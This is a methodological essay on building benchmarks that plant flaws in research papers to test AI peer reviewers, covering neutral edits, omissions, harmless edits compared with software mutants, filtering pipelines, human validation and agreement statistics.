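| Left standing | The conclusion that tutoring raised scores |
| Why it is a flaw | Teachers may have chosen pupils who would have done better anyway |
| What the reviewer needs | The report alone |
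| Objections that count | Any comment that the groups may have differed before the tutoring began |

The last entry is there because reviewers won't use the planter's words, and somebody has to decide whether they have found the same problem. Pointing at the right sentence isn't enough. Xi and colleagues asked reviewers only for suspicious passages, and counted an error as found if a passage was similar enough to one on record or if an AI judge accepted the match. In the bidding example, Grok 4 got credit for returning the sentence with the altered formula even though the judge had rejected the match, so it's unclear whether Grok had identified what was wrong with it. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* has a stricter rule, which requires the reviewer to quote the altered passage and a judge model to agree that the reviewer's explanation identifies the recorded error.

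### Neutral edits

Dycke and Gurevych tested whether flaws made reviews more critical on average, rather than scoring reviewers against a flaw record. They argue that a review weighs many things and can't mention every problem, so a reviewer who doesn't mention a broken argument may have been more concerned that the work wasn't new.

There is no agreed scale for how critical a review ought to be. A score of six may be harsh from one reviewer and generous from another. Dycke and Gurevych therefore compared each reviewer's review of the changed paper with its review of the original. They measured the difference in the number of comments about soundness, the share of positive statements, and the overall score.

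But a review might change after any edit, even one that should make no difference. So they also made neutral edits, which changed the surface of a paper and left its content alone. They switched sentences between the active and passive voice, switched between American and British spelling, added small language mistakes, or disturbed the layout. The effect of a planted flaw is then

$$\text{effect} = (\text{average change after flaws}) - (\text{average change after neutral edits}).$$

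If a reviewer's scores fall by 0.4 points when a paper contains a planted flaw, but also fall by 0.3 points when somebody changes the spelling, the first drop is weak evidence of good judgement.

One of these edits isn't perfectly neutral, since a reviewer may reasonably mark down a paper for careless language. That could hide part of a flaw's effect on the score. The problem is probably small, because the neutral edits had an average effect close to zero for most reviewers.

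The final dataset contained 391 flawed and 540 neutral versions of 133 papers accepted at major AI and language-processing conferences. The three postgraduate researchers examined 92 flawed versions with the edits highlighted. They judged that 90.2% of the edits damaged the paper's soundness, 91.3% were plausible and 79.4% were minimal. But when they judged the same versions, their agreement about damage to soundness was only 0.20, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what random answers would give, which makes the 90.2% figure less reliable. They disagreed most often about edits to conclusions and findings. The word "significant" caused some of the difficulty because it can be a statistical claim or just an adjective.

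Dycke and Gurevych tested twelve automatic reviewers, including general-purpose models with a reviewing prompt, a multi-agent system, and two models trained on peer reviews. None reacted significantly more to flaws than to neutral edits on any of the three measures. Without a correction for multiple tests, two of the 36 comparisons would have passed the usual 5% threshold, about as many as expected by chance.

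A test may find no effect because it can't detect one. To rule this out, Dycke and Gurevych simulated an ideal reviewer by paraphrasing existing reviews of the original papers for each changed version. If the version was flawed, they added a comment about the flaw and lowered the score. This reviewer showed a clear effect on all three measures.

The simulation was much steadier than any real system, though. After only neutral edits to a paper, the simulation's old and new reviews had an overlap of 0.96, where 1 means they made all the same statements. For the real reviewers, the overlap ranged from 0.27 to 0.57. A new objection is harder to detect when about half the review has changed anyway. The simulation therefore shows that the method can detect a steady reviewer's reaction, but some of the real systems may have noticed a few flaws without their averages moving enough to show it.

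The result is also dated. Dycke and Gurevych published the journal version in 2026, but they tested models from 2024 and the first half of 2025, plus one reviewer built on the older Llama 2. Newer models do notice planted errors. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the errors in a set of astrophysics papers after a one-sentence request for a referee report, with no hint that there were errors to find. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9% with the same request, and two small models built for reviewing found less than 3%. The best system in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, which also ran on GPT-5.5, found 71.6% of all planted errors and 83.3% of the false claims, but only 47.3% of the small errors in equations. These studies counted individual errors rather than average shifts in tone, which may explain some of the difference from Dycke and Gurevych's result but is unlikely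 to explain all of it.

### When missing information is a flaw

A planter can also damage a claim by deleting text. Litvak turned to deletions because his first set of errors was too easy for current models. He used a list of 62 kinds of error in experimental psychology to make 100 errors, some by altering text and others by removing it. He deleted a statistical transformation that one paper's analysis required, and a sentence in another paper that explained how the researchers had calculated their main measure.

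The best system caught 71 of the errors and the worst caught 30. Together the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions. In one of these, Litvak had removed the paper's statements about preregistration (publishing the analysis plan in advance) and its assurance that it reported every measure, manipulation and exclusion. Without that assurance, readers can't rule out that the researchers measured many things and reported only the ones that worked. Litvak thinks a careful reviewer would certainly have raised the omission.

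Litvak takes the seven misses as evidence that AI systems are bad at noticing what is missing. He cites a benchmark in which models struggled to identify deleted passages even with the original and edited documents side by side. He may well be right, but it is also possible that some of the deletions weren't flaws. Many honest papers have no preregistration and no assurance of this kind, and a reviewer might reasonably not object. Litvak spot-checked the errors but acknowledges some unease that he did not check all 100 by hand. If a few of the planted errors are not real, they are most likely among the ones that no system caught, since an edit that does no damage gives a reviewer nothing to report.

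Reviewers who ask about every gap are also a nuisance. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* looked at 283 comments that users of a public reviewing tool had downvoted. An AI judge, whose work the researchers checked on a sample, classified 43 of them as requests for detail that the reviewed paper had reasonably left out. A test that counts every unmentioned deletion as a miss will reward reviewers who make such requests.

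The working definition suggests that a missing detail is a flaw if the named claim needs it and the reader has no good reason to assume the favourable answer. Suppose a planter deletes the sentence about drawing lots, and nothing else in the tutoring report explains how pupils were put into groups. Teachers, parents or pupils might have chosen who got tutoring, so the claim that tutoring raised scores no longer has adequate support. If the title still calls the study a randomised trial, most readers will assume that the researchers assigned pupils properly, and the deletion leaves only a gap in the reporting. A planter who deletes a detail therefore has to search the rest of the text for anything that would let a reader fill it in.

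The same test separates some of Litvak's examples. Deleting the explanation of a measure is probably a flaw if the researchers invented the measure for the study, but not if it is a standard questionnaire with published scoring rules. Omitting the assurance about unreported measures is harder to classify. It breaks the rules of some checklists, but how much support it removes depends on how much the reader already trusted the researchers.

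The record for an omission should also list a clear request for the missing information as a way of finding the flaw. A reviewer who sees no account of how the groups were formed can't know that the assignment was biased, so it can only ask how they were formed.

Deleting the conditions from a finding, as Dycke and Gurevych did, avoids most of these difficulties. Suppose a report concludes that tutoring raised scores "among pupils who attended every week", and its results cover only those pupils. If the planter deletes the qualification, the report claims that tutoring raised scores in general. The remaining text then contains an overclaim, which a reviewer can find by comparing the conclusion with the results.

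## Removing changes that do no harm

A planter can carefully target a central claim and still do no damage, usually because less depended on the altered words than the planter thought. Someone has to remove these edits before scoring, because a reviewer that ignores them has made no mistake. Software engineers have faced the same problem for decades.

### Programs that change without breaking

Engineers call a deliberately altered program a mutant. A test kills the mutant if it passes on the original and fails on the altered version. Suppose a program counts up from 0 in steps of one and stops when the count equals 10, and an engineer changes the rule so that it stops when the count is 10 or more. The count always lands exactly on 10, so both versions stop at the same moment and no test can kill the mutant. An equivalent mutant, as *Using Constraints for Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2012)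 defines it, behaves exactly like the original program. For an original $P$ and a mutant $M$, this means

$$M(x) = P(x) \quad \text{for every input } x.$$

An engineer can prove that a mutant is not equivalent by finding one input for which its result differs from the original program's, but matching results don't prove equivalence, because an untested input might still produce a difference. Equivalence is also undecidable, which means that no procedure gives the right answer for every pair of programs. If every test fails to kill a mutant, the engineer may therefore never learn whether it is equivalent or just hard to kill.

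One partial method is to compile the original program and the mutant, then compare the resulting machine code, which identifies about 30% of equivalent mutants according to *Freeing Testers from Polluting Test Objectives* (2017). *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2026) mentions a neural network that classified mutants with 90% accuracy, but only on 582 mutants made with two kinds of edit. *Cerebro* (2021), a study of how to select useful mutants, cites early research in which people misjudged about 20% of mutants. For its own data, the study assumed that any mutant was equivalent if neither the developers' tests nor automatically generated ones killed it.

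Equivalent mutants distort test results because they count as faults even though they introduce none. They are also surprisingly common, according to work cited in *Will My Tests Tell Me If I Break This Code?* (2016).

*Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (2025) describes a system that avoids most of this problem. It creates mutants and then writes tests to kill them. Meta's engineers see only the successful tests, so they don't have to deal with equivalent mutants, because no test can kill one. The system also uses a language model to look for equivalent mutants, but only to avoid wasting computing time on them.

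People who plant flaws in prose can't copy this. The closest thing to a killed mutant would be a flaw that some reviewer objected to, but reviewers also object to sound work, so an objection is weak evidence of a real flaw. A test made up only of flaws that reviewers had already caught would also be a poor measure of what they miss.

An edit to prose can also be harmless in more ways than an edit to code. An equivalent mutant has to behave identically on every input, whereas an edit to a report can change a fact and still do no damage. The tutoring trial's conclusion, for example, is equally well supported whether the programme lasted 11 weeks or 12. The planter does have an advantage over the engineer, because the flaw record names a particular claim. The planter only has to work out whether that claim has lost support, not whether the whole document would serve every reader equally well.

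### Four kinds of harmless edit

The following tests don't need a program to run, though each still needs some judgement.

| Why the edit is harmless | Test | Example from the tutoring report |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing depends on the altered value | Search the document for every use of the value, and look for a claim that would have to change | The programme lasts 11 weeks instead of 12 |
| The new value still meets the stated requirement | Find the requirement and put the new value into it | The report says the trial needed at least 300 pupils, and the edit lowers the number from 400 to 350 |
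| The edit restates an assumption or limitation that the authors already admit | Raise the recorded objection against the original | The report admits that it has no scores for pupils who moved away, and the edit says so again in the conclusion |
| Readers will take the edit for a typo | Ask someone who has not seen the original what the passage was meant to say | "The 4000 pupils" appears in a report whose tables all add up to 400 |

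A search for other uses of a value can miss a dependence that the text doesn't state. If the edit had cut the programme from 12 weeks to 12 minutes, no other sentence would contradict it, but few readers would believe that 12 minutes of tutoring raised scores. The planter should therefore also ask whether the new value makes the conclusion less believable.

Requirements are usually explicit in mathematics. If a proof works for any step size below 0.1, changing the step from 0.05 to 0.02 does no harm. Elsewhere the document may not state a requirement, as when Dycke and Gurevych's model lowered a consistency score from 0.907 to 0.807. A planter who can't find a threshold in the document should put one in the flaw record, or choose a value that no reasonable threshold would allow.

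An edit that repeats an admitted limitation is easy to mistake for a real flaw because the objection to it is often correct. A reviewer may complain, for example, that the tutoring trial lost track of some pupils. But that complaint applies equally to the original, so the reviewer gets credit for finding a weakness that the edit did not introduce.

Whether an edit is only a typo depends on the rest of the document. If a report gives 4000 pupils but its tables add up to 400, readers will correct the number and the conclusion is unaffected. If the number of pupils appeared nowhere else, the edit would make the trial look ten times larger. A planter who counts any contradiction within the text as a flaw would keep the edit even when the tables give the right number, which is another reason to choose the standard before filtering.

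Some edits are harmless by construction, such as replacing a word with a synonym or writing $\sum_j x_j$ for $\sum_i x_i$. These make good neutral edits and are a problem only if someone records them as flaws.

### How 13,179 errors became 713

Xi and colleagues used automatic filters on FLAWS, their large collection of planted errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5 each wrote one error for every claim they had extracted from the same 623 papers. Fresh copies of the model that wrote the errors then filtered them.

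| Errors remaining | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the model | 4,025 | 9,154 |
| Judged valid | 4,008 | 9,105 |
| Judged hard to find | 3,373 | 1,722 |
| Original passage located in the paper | 2,971 | 1,358 |
| Missed by a fresh copy of the model | 1,560 | 632 |
| Edited paper compiled into a PDF | 1,287 | 468 |
| One chosen at random per paper | 448 | 265 |

The final set has 713 flawed versions, each with one error. There were only 623 original papers, so at least 90 of them appear twice, once with an error from each model.

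The filters removed 10,155 errors for being too easy and 66 for being invalid. That is surprisingly few invalid errors for edits that nobody had checked. By comparison, when Yang and colleagues asked a model to insert bugs into code, 44% of the results broke no test.

One reason may be that the validity filter checked so little. Xi and colleagues describe two checks: the edited text must not announce that it contains an error, and it must not simply bring up a limitation the paper already has. Their full instructions to the model include a third, that the edit should introduce a plausible and non-trivial oversight, but give no method for deciding this, such as looking for a claim that depends on the altered passage. The instructions also begin with the statement that the researchers have introduced a sophisticated, realistic error, and they include the planter's explanation of it, so a model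 would have to contradict its instructions to conclude that an edit was harmless.

The filters for easy errors were much stricter. The model first discarded any error that it estimated an AI reviewer would find about 20% of the time or more. For each remaining error, the researchers gave a fresh copy of the model the edited paper, told it that someone had broken one of the paper's claims, and asked it to list up to ten suspicious passages. They dropped the error if any of these closely matched a passage on record.

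When Xi and colleagues looked at some of what these filters removed, they found trivial mathematical errors, direct contradictions within the paper, methods that could not work, and violations of well-known principles in the field. These obvious errors are also the easiest for a checker to confirm. An edit that contradicts the next paragraph is almost certainly a flaw by some standard. If two copies of a model fail to notice an edit, it may be a subtle flaw or it may be harmless.

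Of GPT 5's errors, 15.7% of those confined to the literature review survived, compared with about 7% overall. Xi and colleagues suggest that errors in the sections with high survival rates are subtler. But a paper's conclusions tend to depend less on its literature review than on its methods, so some of these edits may have survived because they mattered less.

The human check of 59 papers was fairly reassuring, since people rejected only two of GPT 5's errors and six of Gemini's. But some of the rejected edits only drew attention to an existing limitation, and the validity filter should have caught these because it specifically checked for that problem.

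Two people independently judged each error in 29 of the 59 papers, chosen at random. They agreed every time and accepted 57 of the 58 errors, rejecting one because a reader could not identify it from the paper alone. If those judgements are part of the larger count, all six of Gemini's rejected errors came from the other 30 papers. That split would happen by chance only about 1% of the time, so the checkers may have been more lenient with one group of papers than with the other.

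On the final set, GPT 5 did best among five models from 2025, finding 39.1% of the errors when it could list ten passages. Gemini 2.5 Pro came last with 19.8%. GPT 5 found 30.9% of the errors it had written, although a copy of GPT 5 had missed all of them during filtering. The final scoring was more generous than the filter's, but part of the difference is probably luck. A single miss by a model is weak evidence that an error is subtle and no evidence that it is real.

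### A checklist that asks for evidence

*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* has a more demanding filter. Gemini 3 Flash wrote 3,670 errors for 74 papers in eight fields, each with an explanation of how a careful reader could confirm it from the paper. A simple structural check removed edits that changed nothing, overlapped with another edit or broke the formatting, which left 3,577. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then checked these errors, and the researchers removed duplicates and inserted the remaining 3,365 into the papers.

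For each edit, a program searched the rest of the paper for passages that mentioned the same symbols, quantities or names. The verifier received up to five of these passages, along with the original text, the edited text, the type of error and the surrounding sentences. It then answered four yes-or-no questions:

1. Does the edited passage make sense when read by itself?
2. Is there concrete evidence to judge it against, either elsewhere in the paper or because the edit introduces a plain fault of method?
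3. Does the edit contradict that evidence?
4. Does it look like a typo or a cosmetic change?

An edit passed only if the answers were yes, yes, yes and no. Of the four edits in the tutoring report, probably only the genuine flaw would pass. Letting teachers choose the pupils introduces a fault that the original had avoided. The changes to 11 weeks and to medians would fail for lack of evidence, because nothing else in the report mentions the programme's length or how the researchers compared scores. The edit involving "suggests" would fail too, because the checklist treats a change in hedging as cosmetic unless it reverses the conclusion.

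The search and the questions cover altered values that nothing depends on, values that still meet their bounds, and typos. They don't cover edits where the recorded objection would also apply to the original, the only kind of harmless edit Xi and colleagues asked about. A planter could use both sets of questions with little extra work.

In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, one author then examined 40 of the surviving edits, ten from each of four categories. The author saw the original, the edit, the planter's explanation and the verifier's evidence, and judged 33 edits to be valid errors, two not to be errors and five to be ambiguous.

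| Type of edit | Judged valid | Share found by the best reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Small changes to equations | 8 of 10 | 47.3% |
| False claims | 7 of 10 | 83.3% |
| Faulty reasoning in proofs | 9 of 10 | 70.0% |
| Faulty experiments or analysis | 9 of 10 | 85.2% |

The overall validity rate in the audit is 82.5%, but the full set contains far more edits to equations (1,042) and claims (1,123) than to proofs (221). Weighting each category by its size in the full set lowers the estimate to about 80%.

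Some of the doubtful edits altered only part of a number, as when $5 \times 10^{-6}$ became the meaningless $5 \times 10^{-12}\,10^{-6}$. The verifier had checked the edits before the program inserted them, and no later automatic step checked the finished expression. Planters should repeat their checks on the finished document, especially if it contains several flaws, because one edit may remove the passage that proves another wrong.

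Other doubtful edits introduced factual claims that no particular passage contradicted. The auditor considered these claims unsupported rather than provably wrong. If a flaw has to contradict something in the paper, these claims don't count, but if lack of support is enough, some of them should. The best reviewer flagged a larger share of the edited claims than the auditor had accepted. Ten examples are too few to conclude much from this, but a reviewer can reasonably object to an unsupported claim even if nothing proves it false.

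That reviewer was OpenAIReview, an open-source system that reads a paper one passage at a time while keeping a running summary. It found 71.6% of the errors in 24 of the papers when running on GPT-5.5 and 68.1% when running on Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 alone found 59.8% when given the whole paper and a single request. Reviewer3, a commercial system that lists only a few high-priority problems, found 26.5%. The six models that the researchers tried with OpenAIReview found 83.3% between them, so at least that share of the edits gave some reviewer a reason to object.

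### Whether a model can judge its own errors

A model that mistakes a harmless edit for a flaw while writing it may well make the same mistake while checking it. Xi and colleagues provide an indirect test, because their next filter partly checked the models' predictions about the errors they had planted. Gemini had rated each of 2,971 errors hard to find, meaning that a reviewer should catch it less than about 20% of the time. A fresh copy of Gemini found 47% of them. A fresh copy of GPT 5 found 53% of the 1,358 errors that GPT 5 had rated hard. The fresh copies had an advantage because they were told that a claim had been broken, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the models were poor judges of how hard their errors were to find.

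The evidence on validity is less direct. Each model approved more than 99% of its own errors, and people later rejected 10% of Gemini's remaining errors and 3% of GPT 5's. These figures aren't directly comparable, because removing easy flaws raises the share of false ones among those that remain. Still, the filter let through some edits that people could recognise as harmless.

Models may also find their own errors easier to recognise. *PaperAudit-Bench* (Tu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) had eight models each plant 10 to 20 errors in AI conference papers and compared how well ten models found them. Detectors were often more precise on errors planted by the same model, meaning that a larger share of the problems they reported matched the record of planted errors. Claude 4.5 had the best combined score for precision and coverage on its own errors but only the seventh best on GPT-5's. Grok 4, however,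 ranked third on GPT-5's errors and sixth on its own. Where the advantage exists, a model may find an error it planted partly because it uses the same idea of what an error looks like for both tasks.

Tu and colleagues report that quality control removed failed and implausible errors and left more than ten of the roughly fifteen in each paper. The procedure they describe in detail requires the planter to copy the original passage exactly, so a program can find and replace it. This confirms that an edit was made, but not that it did any harm.

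*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* used a verifier from another company, which is a sensible precaution. The resulting set was still not clean, and the study can't show how much that choice helped because no second model judged the same edits. The researchers also warn that the planter and the verifier may share biases with the AI reviewers under test. If all of them favour errors that language models notice easily, detection rates would overstate how well the reviewers find the errors that human experts care about.

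The material given to the judge probably affects its verdict too. Xi and colleagues gave their judge the planter's explanation, so it read the case for the edit before assessing it. The verifier in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* worked from passages in the paper instead. A planter could go further and give the judge both versions in random order, without identifying the original. The judge would then say which version better supports the named claim, with "no difference" as an allowed answer.

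Planters can also test the filter. They could make 50 neutral edits, write a plausible explanation of why each is a serious flaw, and mix them in with the real candidates. If the filter approves 45 of the 50, its approval is very weak evidence that any of the other edits does harm.

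## Having people judge whether the change made the work worse

Filters can remove edits that plainly do nothing, but a person still has to judge whether each remaining edit made the report worse. This is much easier than judging whether the whole report is correct, since few reports are free of mistakes and finding them all could take weeks. The judge can concentrate on the edited passage, even if there are mistakes elsewhere in the report.

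### Comparing the two versions

*Tampered ML*, the collection of paired machine-learning proposals, uses this comparative standard. The original may have any number of faults. The changed version only has to be less sound in the respect that the planter edited:

$$s(\text{changed version}) < s(\text{original}),$$

where $s$ is how well the edited part of the work supports the named claim, given everything that the planter left alone.

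Suppose the tutoring trial tested only reading and used unusually experienced tutors. A critic might dismiss the trial for either reason, but could still see that letting teachers choose the pupils made it worse, because both versions of the report share the other weaknesses. Planters can therefore use ordinary reports instead of searching for perfect ones, and judges don't have to agree on how good the original was.

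The standard fails when the original is so weak that the edit can't make it much worse. If 300 of the 400 pupils had missed the final test, the report would hardly support its conclusion even with a fair lottery. The standard also fails when the original already contains the planted flaw. For example, the report might state that the researchers drew lots, then state two pages later that teachers could swap pupils afterwards. Letting teachers choose from the start would then make little difference.

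If judges prefer the original, that is evidence the edit did damage, but not that a reviewer could see the damage in the changed version alone. The working definition also requires the damage to be visible, so the planter has to check that separately.

### Edits that repair the original

When the original is imperfect, a planter can also improve it by accident. In the tutoring report, the planter removed an overclaim by writing "suggests". Disclosing a limitation or replacing a poor choice can also repair a report.

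Suppose 30 pupils missed a trial's final test and the original report doesn't mention them. The person planting the flaw has the trial's records and adds a sentence about the missing pupils, because their absence weakens the conclusion. But it weakened the conclusion just as much in the original, where readers couldn't see the problem. The change makes the report more honest and leaves its conclusion as well supported as before.

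Or suppose the original compared all the untutored pupils with only those tutored pupils who attended at least half of their sessions, and the planter changes this to compare everyone the lottery placed in each group. Pupils who keep attending are probably keener than those who drop out, so the original had lost the balance that the lottery created, and the change restores it. The planter expected the change to make the analysis worse, for the plausible-sounding reason that pupils who never turned up can't show what tutoring does.

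Planters are badly placed to notice a repair because they have already written down why the edit is a flaw. A judge who doesn't know which version came first has no such explanation to defend, so the blind comparison suggested earlier for AI judges is useful with people too. If several people compare the versions, their answers suggest different things about the edit:

| Blind answers | Most likely explanation |
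|---|---|
| Nearly all prefer the original | The edit is a real flaw |
| Nearly all prefer the changed version | The edit is an accidental repair |
| Nearly all see no difference | The edit is harmless |
| The judges are divided | The edit is debatable, or some judges missed the flaw |

These are only likely explanations. Judges might all prefer a flawed version because it sounds more rigorous, so someone eventually has to show them the flaw record and ask again, as *Tampered ML* did.

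### How *Tampered ML* makes its pairs

The source material is 981 papers that three leading machine-learning conferences selected for a talk or a special mention between 2024 and 2026. Language models picked an important experiment from each suitable paper and listed its facts, such as the data, procedure, controls and measures. To avoid guessing, they marked any detail missing from the paper as "unspecified". They then turned the list into a proposal, typically about 1,050 words long. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 used the list to plan a flaw and edited the proposal to include it. The median edit changed 2% of the text, roughly 20 words, and every edit changed less than 10%.

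Each pair had to pass a series of checks, which the researchers call gates.

| Requirement | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| The list of facts matches the paper | Invented details, or details mixed up from several experiments |
| The original proposal matches the list | Mistakes made while turning the list into prose |
| The original is consistent and makes sense by itself | Originals that look flawed because something is missing |
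| The edited detail departs from what the paper did | Edits that happen to match another experiment in the same paper |
| No single way of running the experiment fits both versions | Edits that change only the wording |
| A reader can detect the flaw without the paper | Flaws that only the planter could know about |
| Nothing in the text gives away which version is changed | Pairs that a model could solve by spotting odd prose |

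Requiring edits to depart from the paper helps exclude debatable ones. Researchers often run several variants of an experiment, and an edit that reproduces one of those variants is probably a defensible choice.

Pairs that failed a gate got a single repair or a new attempt, and the researchers discarded those that failed again. Claude models ran all the gates, and Opus 4.6, which also planted the flaws, ran most of them. No gate directly tests whether the changed version is worse. The closest one tests whether a reader can detect the flaw, which presupposes that there is one.

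The researchers then removed pairs that a group of models had solved in both orders, which left 1,858. In about a fifth of them, the flaw is that something else changes along with the factor under test, as it would if the tutored pupils also got new textbooks. In 2.8%, the method uses information it shouldn't have, such as the answers to its own final test.

### How well the models judged

Models compared each pair twice, once in each order, to pick the sounder design. A model choosing at random would pick the original half the time, and would pick it in both orders for a quarter of the pairs.

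Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 5 did best, picking the original in 86% to 88% of individual presentations and in both orders for 78% to 79% of the pairs. Fable 5 refused to answer in at least one order on 7.8% of the pairs, and its headline figure uses Opus 5's answers for those pairs. If refusals count as errors, Fable 5 was correct in both orders on 73.5% of the pairs. Opus 4.6, which had planted the flaws, scored only 43%. The selection of difficult pairs may have lowered that score, but it is another sign that a model that can write a flaw can't necessarily judge one.

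When a model got a pair right in only one order, it was usually the order with the original first. The researchers have no clear explanation for this. They asked Opus 4.7 to compare the models' reasoning in these half-right cases with the flaw record, and in 85.5% of them the model had identified the recorded flaw for the recorded reason. So the models had often noticed the problem but didn't give it enough weight in the other order. One model called the exclusion of failed cases a red flag in one order and praised it in the other.

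Models also tended to favour flawed designs that were more specific, more open about their procedures or closer to common practice. In one case the flawed design gave the method information it shouldn't have had, and a model preferred it because it disclosed this leak, whereas the original left the procedure unspecified. Disclosure improves a report if the weakness was already there, as with the 30 missing pupils, but here the edit had introduced the weakness it disclosed.

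Reviewers rarely have a sound version to compare with the one they are reviewing, so for 1,000 of the pairs, the researchers had models rate each design separately from 0 to 100. Each model rated every design three times and got a pair right if its average rating was higher for the original, with half a mark for a tie. Opus 5 again came first, but with only 68.8%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 67.6%. Guessing would give 50%. Every model scored between 4 and 19 percentage points lower than it had when comparing the two designs directly.

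A model often solved different pairs by comparison than by separate rating, and the correlation between the two was only 0.17 to 0.26. An AI reviewer's ability to choose between two versions is therefore weak evidence that it will notice the same flaw in an ordinary document. People may have the same difficulty, in which case some planted flaws that human judges accept after seeing both versions would be very hard for anyone to find in the changed version alone.

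### What the human judges decided

The researchers also had people judge 210 pairs. An annotation company recruited 83 judges with graduate-level training in machine learning, who judged 100 of the pairs. Nine specialists, who all had doctorates or were close to finishing them, judged the other 110. For each pair, judges saw the two designs in random order with the differences highlighted, chose the sounder one or answered "unclear", and gave reasons. They then learned which design was the original, read the description of the flaw, and gave a verdict.

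"Valid" meant the flaw was real and serious enough to make the original clearly better. "Ambiguous" covered flaws that might be real but were too minor or uncertain to include. "Invalid" covered defensible alternatives, flaws the original already had, and edits that improved the design.

The researchers deliberately chose a large share of difficult pairs. They measured difficulty by how many of three strong models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7) had picked the original in both orders.

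| Models that solved the pair | Pairs in the full set | Pairs judged | Valid | Share valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 290 | 79 | 52 | 66% |
| One | 229 | 43 | 32 | 74% |
| Two | 376 | 47 | 44 | 94% |
| All three | 963 | 41 | 38 | 93% |
| Total | 1,858 | 210 | 166 | 79% |

The validity rate is 66% among the pairs that all three models missed, and about 93% among those that at least two of them solved. The overall 79% is too low as an estimate for the full set, because more than a third of the judged pairs came from the hardest group, which makes up only 16% of the set. Weighting each group by its true size gives

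$$\frac{290 \cdot \frac{52}{79} + 229 \cdot \frac{32}{43} + 376 \cdot \frac{44}{47} + 963 \cdot \frac{38}{41}}{1858} \approx \frac{191 + 170 + 352 + 893}{1858} \approx 86\%.$$

The researchers give a margin of error of about plus or minus five percentage points. The easiest group has over half the weight in the estimate but only 41 of the 210 judged pairs. If judges had rejected three more of those 41, the estimate would have fallen to about 83%. The calculation also assumes that the judged pairs resemble the rest of their group, but 82 of the 210 were not in the final set. The researchers had made those 82 from other papers that suited the judges' expertise.

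A more serious doubt concerns the order of the questions. The judges' blind choices were much less favourable to the planted flaws than their final verdicts:

| Blind choice | Pairs | Valid | Ambiguous | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original | 123 | 114 | 9 | 0 |
| The changed version | 73 | 46 | 14 | 13 |
| Unclear | 14 | 6 | 4 | 4 |

The judges picked the original in 59% of cases and the changed version in 35%. On the 79 pairs that all three models missed, they picked the original 40 times and the changed version 34 times, barely better than chance. They still accepted 52 of these pairs as valid.

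Over the whole sample, judges chose the changed version 73 times, and in 46 of those cases they ended up saying the original was clearly better. The flaws may have been subtle, so that judges recognised them only once somebody pointed them out. The flaw description may also have influenced the judges, especially as it came from the people running the study. Both probably happened. In only 114 of the 210 pairs (54%) did the judge choose the original blind and then call the flaw valid. Requiring both is too strict a measure of validity, because a careful person can miss a real flaw. But this is the only part of the result that the flaw description can't have caused.

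Planters can test human judges much as they would test an automatic filter. For a few pairs, they tell the judges that the original is the flawed version and see how often the judges accept a plausible reason for that claim.

The blind choices are more informative about accidental repairs. All 17 invalid verdicts came from judges who had preferred the changed version or hadn't been able to choose. The "invalid" label covers improvements, defensible alternatives and flaws that were there from the start, so at most 17 of the 210 edits, or 8%, were repairs according to the final verdicts, and the true number is probably smaller. A separate label for improvements would have added no work and shown how many edits the judges considered repairs.

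When judges reported high confidence in their blind choice, they later called 90% of the pairs valid, compared with 69% at medium confidence and 46% at low confidence. Planters with few judges could therefore send the low-confidence edits to another person first.

### Legitimate alternatives and trade-offs

For most of the 44 pairs that judges did not accept, they agreed that the edit changed the experiment's method, but not that it made the experiment clearly worse. They saw a legitimate alternative, a trade-off, or a problem whose seriousness depended on details missing from the proposal. One judge wrote, "I think both are valid choices, and probably both should be reported."

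Suppose a planter replaces the national reading test in the tutoring trial with one that the school wrote. The national test lets readers compare the results with other schools, but the school's test may be closer to what the tutors taught. A judge could therefore reasonably see a gain where the planter recorded a loss. Whether the change is a flaw depends on what the researchers wanted to know, so stating the trial's claim settles some of these disputes. If the claim is that tutoring improved reading in general, a test written around the tutors' lessons is weaker evidence for it.

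Judges rejected other pairs because the change was too small to matter, the proposal left out a detail they needed, or the flaw record gave the wrong reason. A wrong reason is easier to fix than a harmless edit because the planted change may still damage the work, and the planter can correct the record and ask another judge.

Each pair had only one judge because the researchers had limited access to experts and preferred to cover more pairs. They did check some of the verdicts themselves. But with one verdict per pair, nobody can tell whether an unusual verdict reflects the edit or the judge.

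### Measuring whether judges agree

Suppose two judges each look at the same 100 edits and call 90 of them valid.

| | Judge B: valid | Judge B: not valid |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A: valid | 82 | 8 |
| Judge A: not valid | 8 | 2 |

They give the same verdict on 84 edits, which looks like good agreement. But two judges who each rejected ten edits at random would agree on about 82, simply because both accept nearly everything. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, compares the observed agreement $P_o$ with the agreement $P_e$ expected by chance:

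$$P_e = 0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82, \qquad \kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e} = \frac{0.84 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.11.$$

That is barely above 0, the value expected by chance. If the judges had instead both accepted 42 edits and both rejected 42, with the same 16 disagreements, raw agreement would still be 84% but kappa would be 0.68.

Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* explains that it arises when one answer is very common in the material, or when at least one judge favours that answer. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* includes a case where agreement is high but kappa is negative. This happens if each judge rejects five edits that the other accepts, and both accept the remaining 90.

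Kappa can also change greatly with a single judgment when rejections are rare. The two people who double-checked 58 of Xi and colleagues' errors rejected the same one and accepted the rest, which gives a perfect kappa of 1. If one of them had accepted that error too, they would still have agreed on 98% of the errors, but kappa would have been 0.

A low kappa therefore doesn't always mean that the judges were careless. Dycke and Gurevych's checkers judged 90.2% of the edits damaging, and their raw agreement was probably about 86% even though their kappa was only 0.20. In the example with 100 edits, at least one judge rejected 18, but both rejected only two, about one more than expected by chance. The judges may be right that roughly 90% of the edits are valid, but they still can't reliably tell the planter which ones to throw out.

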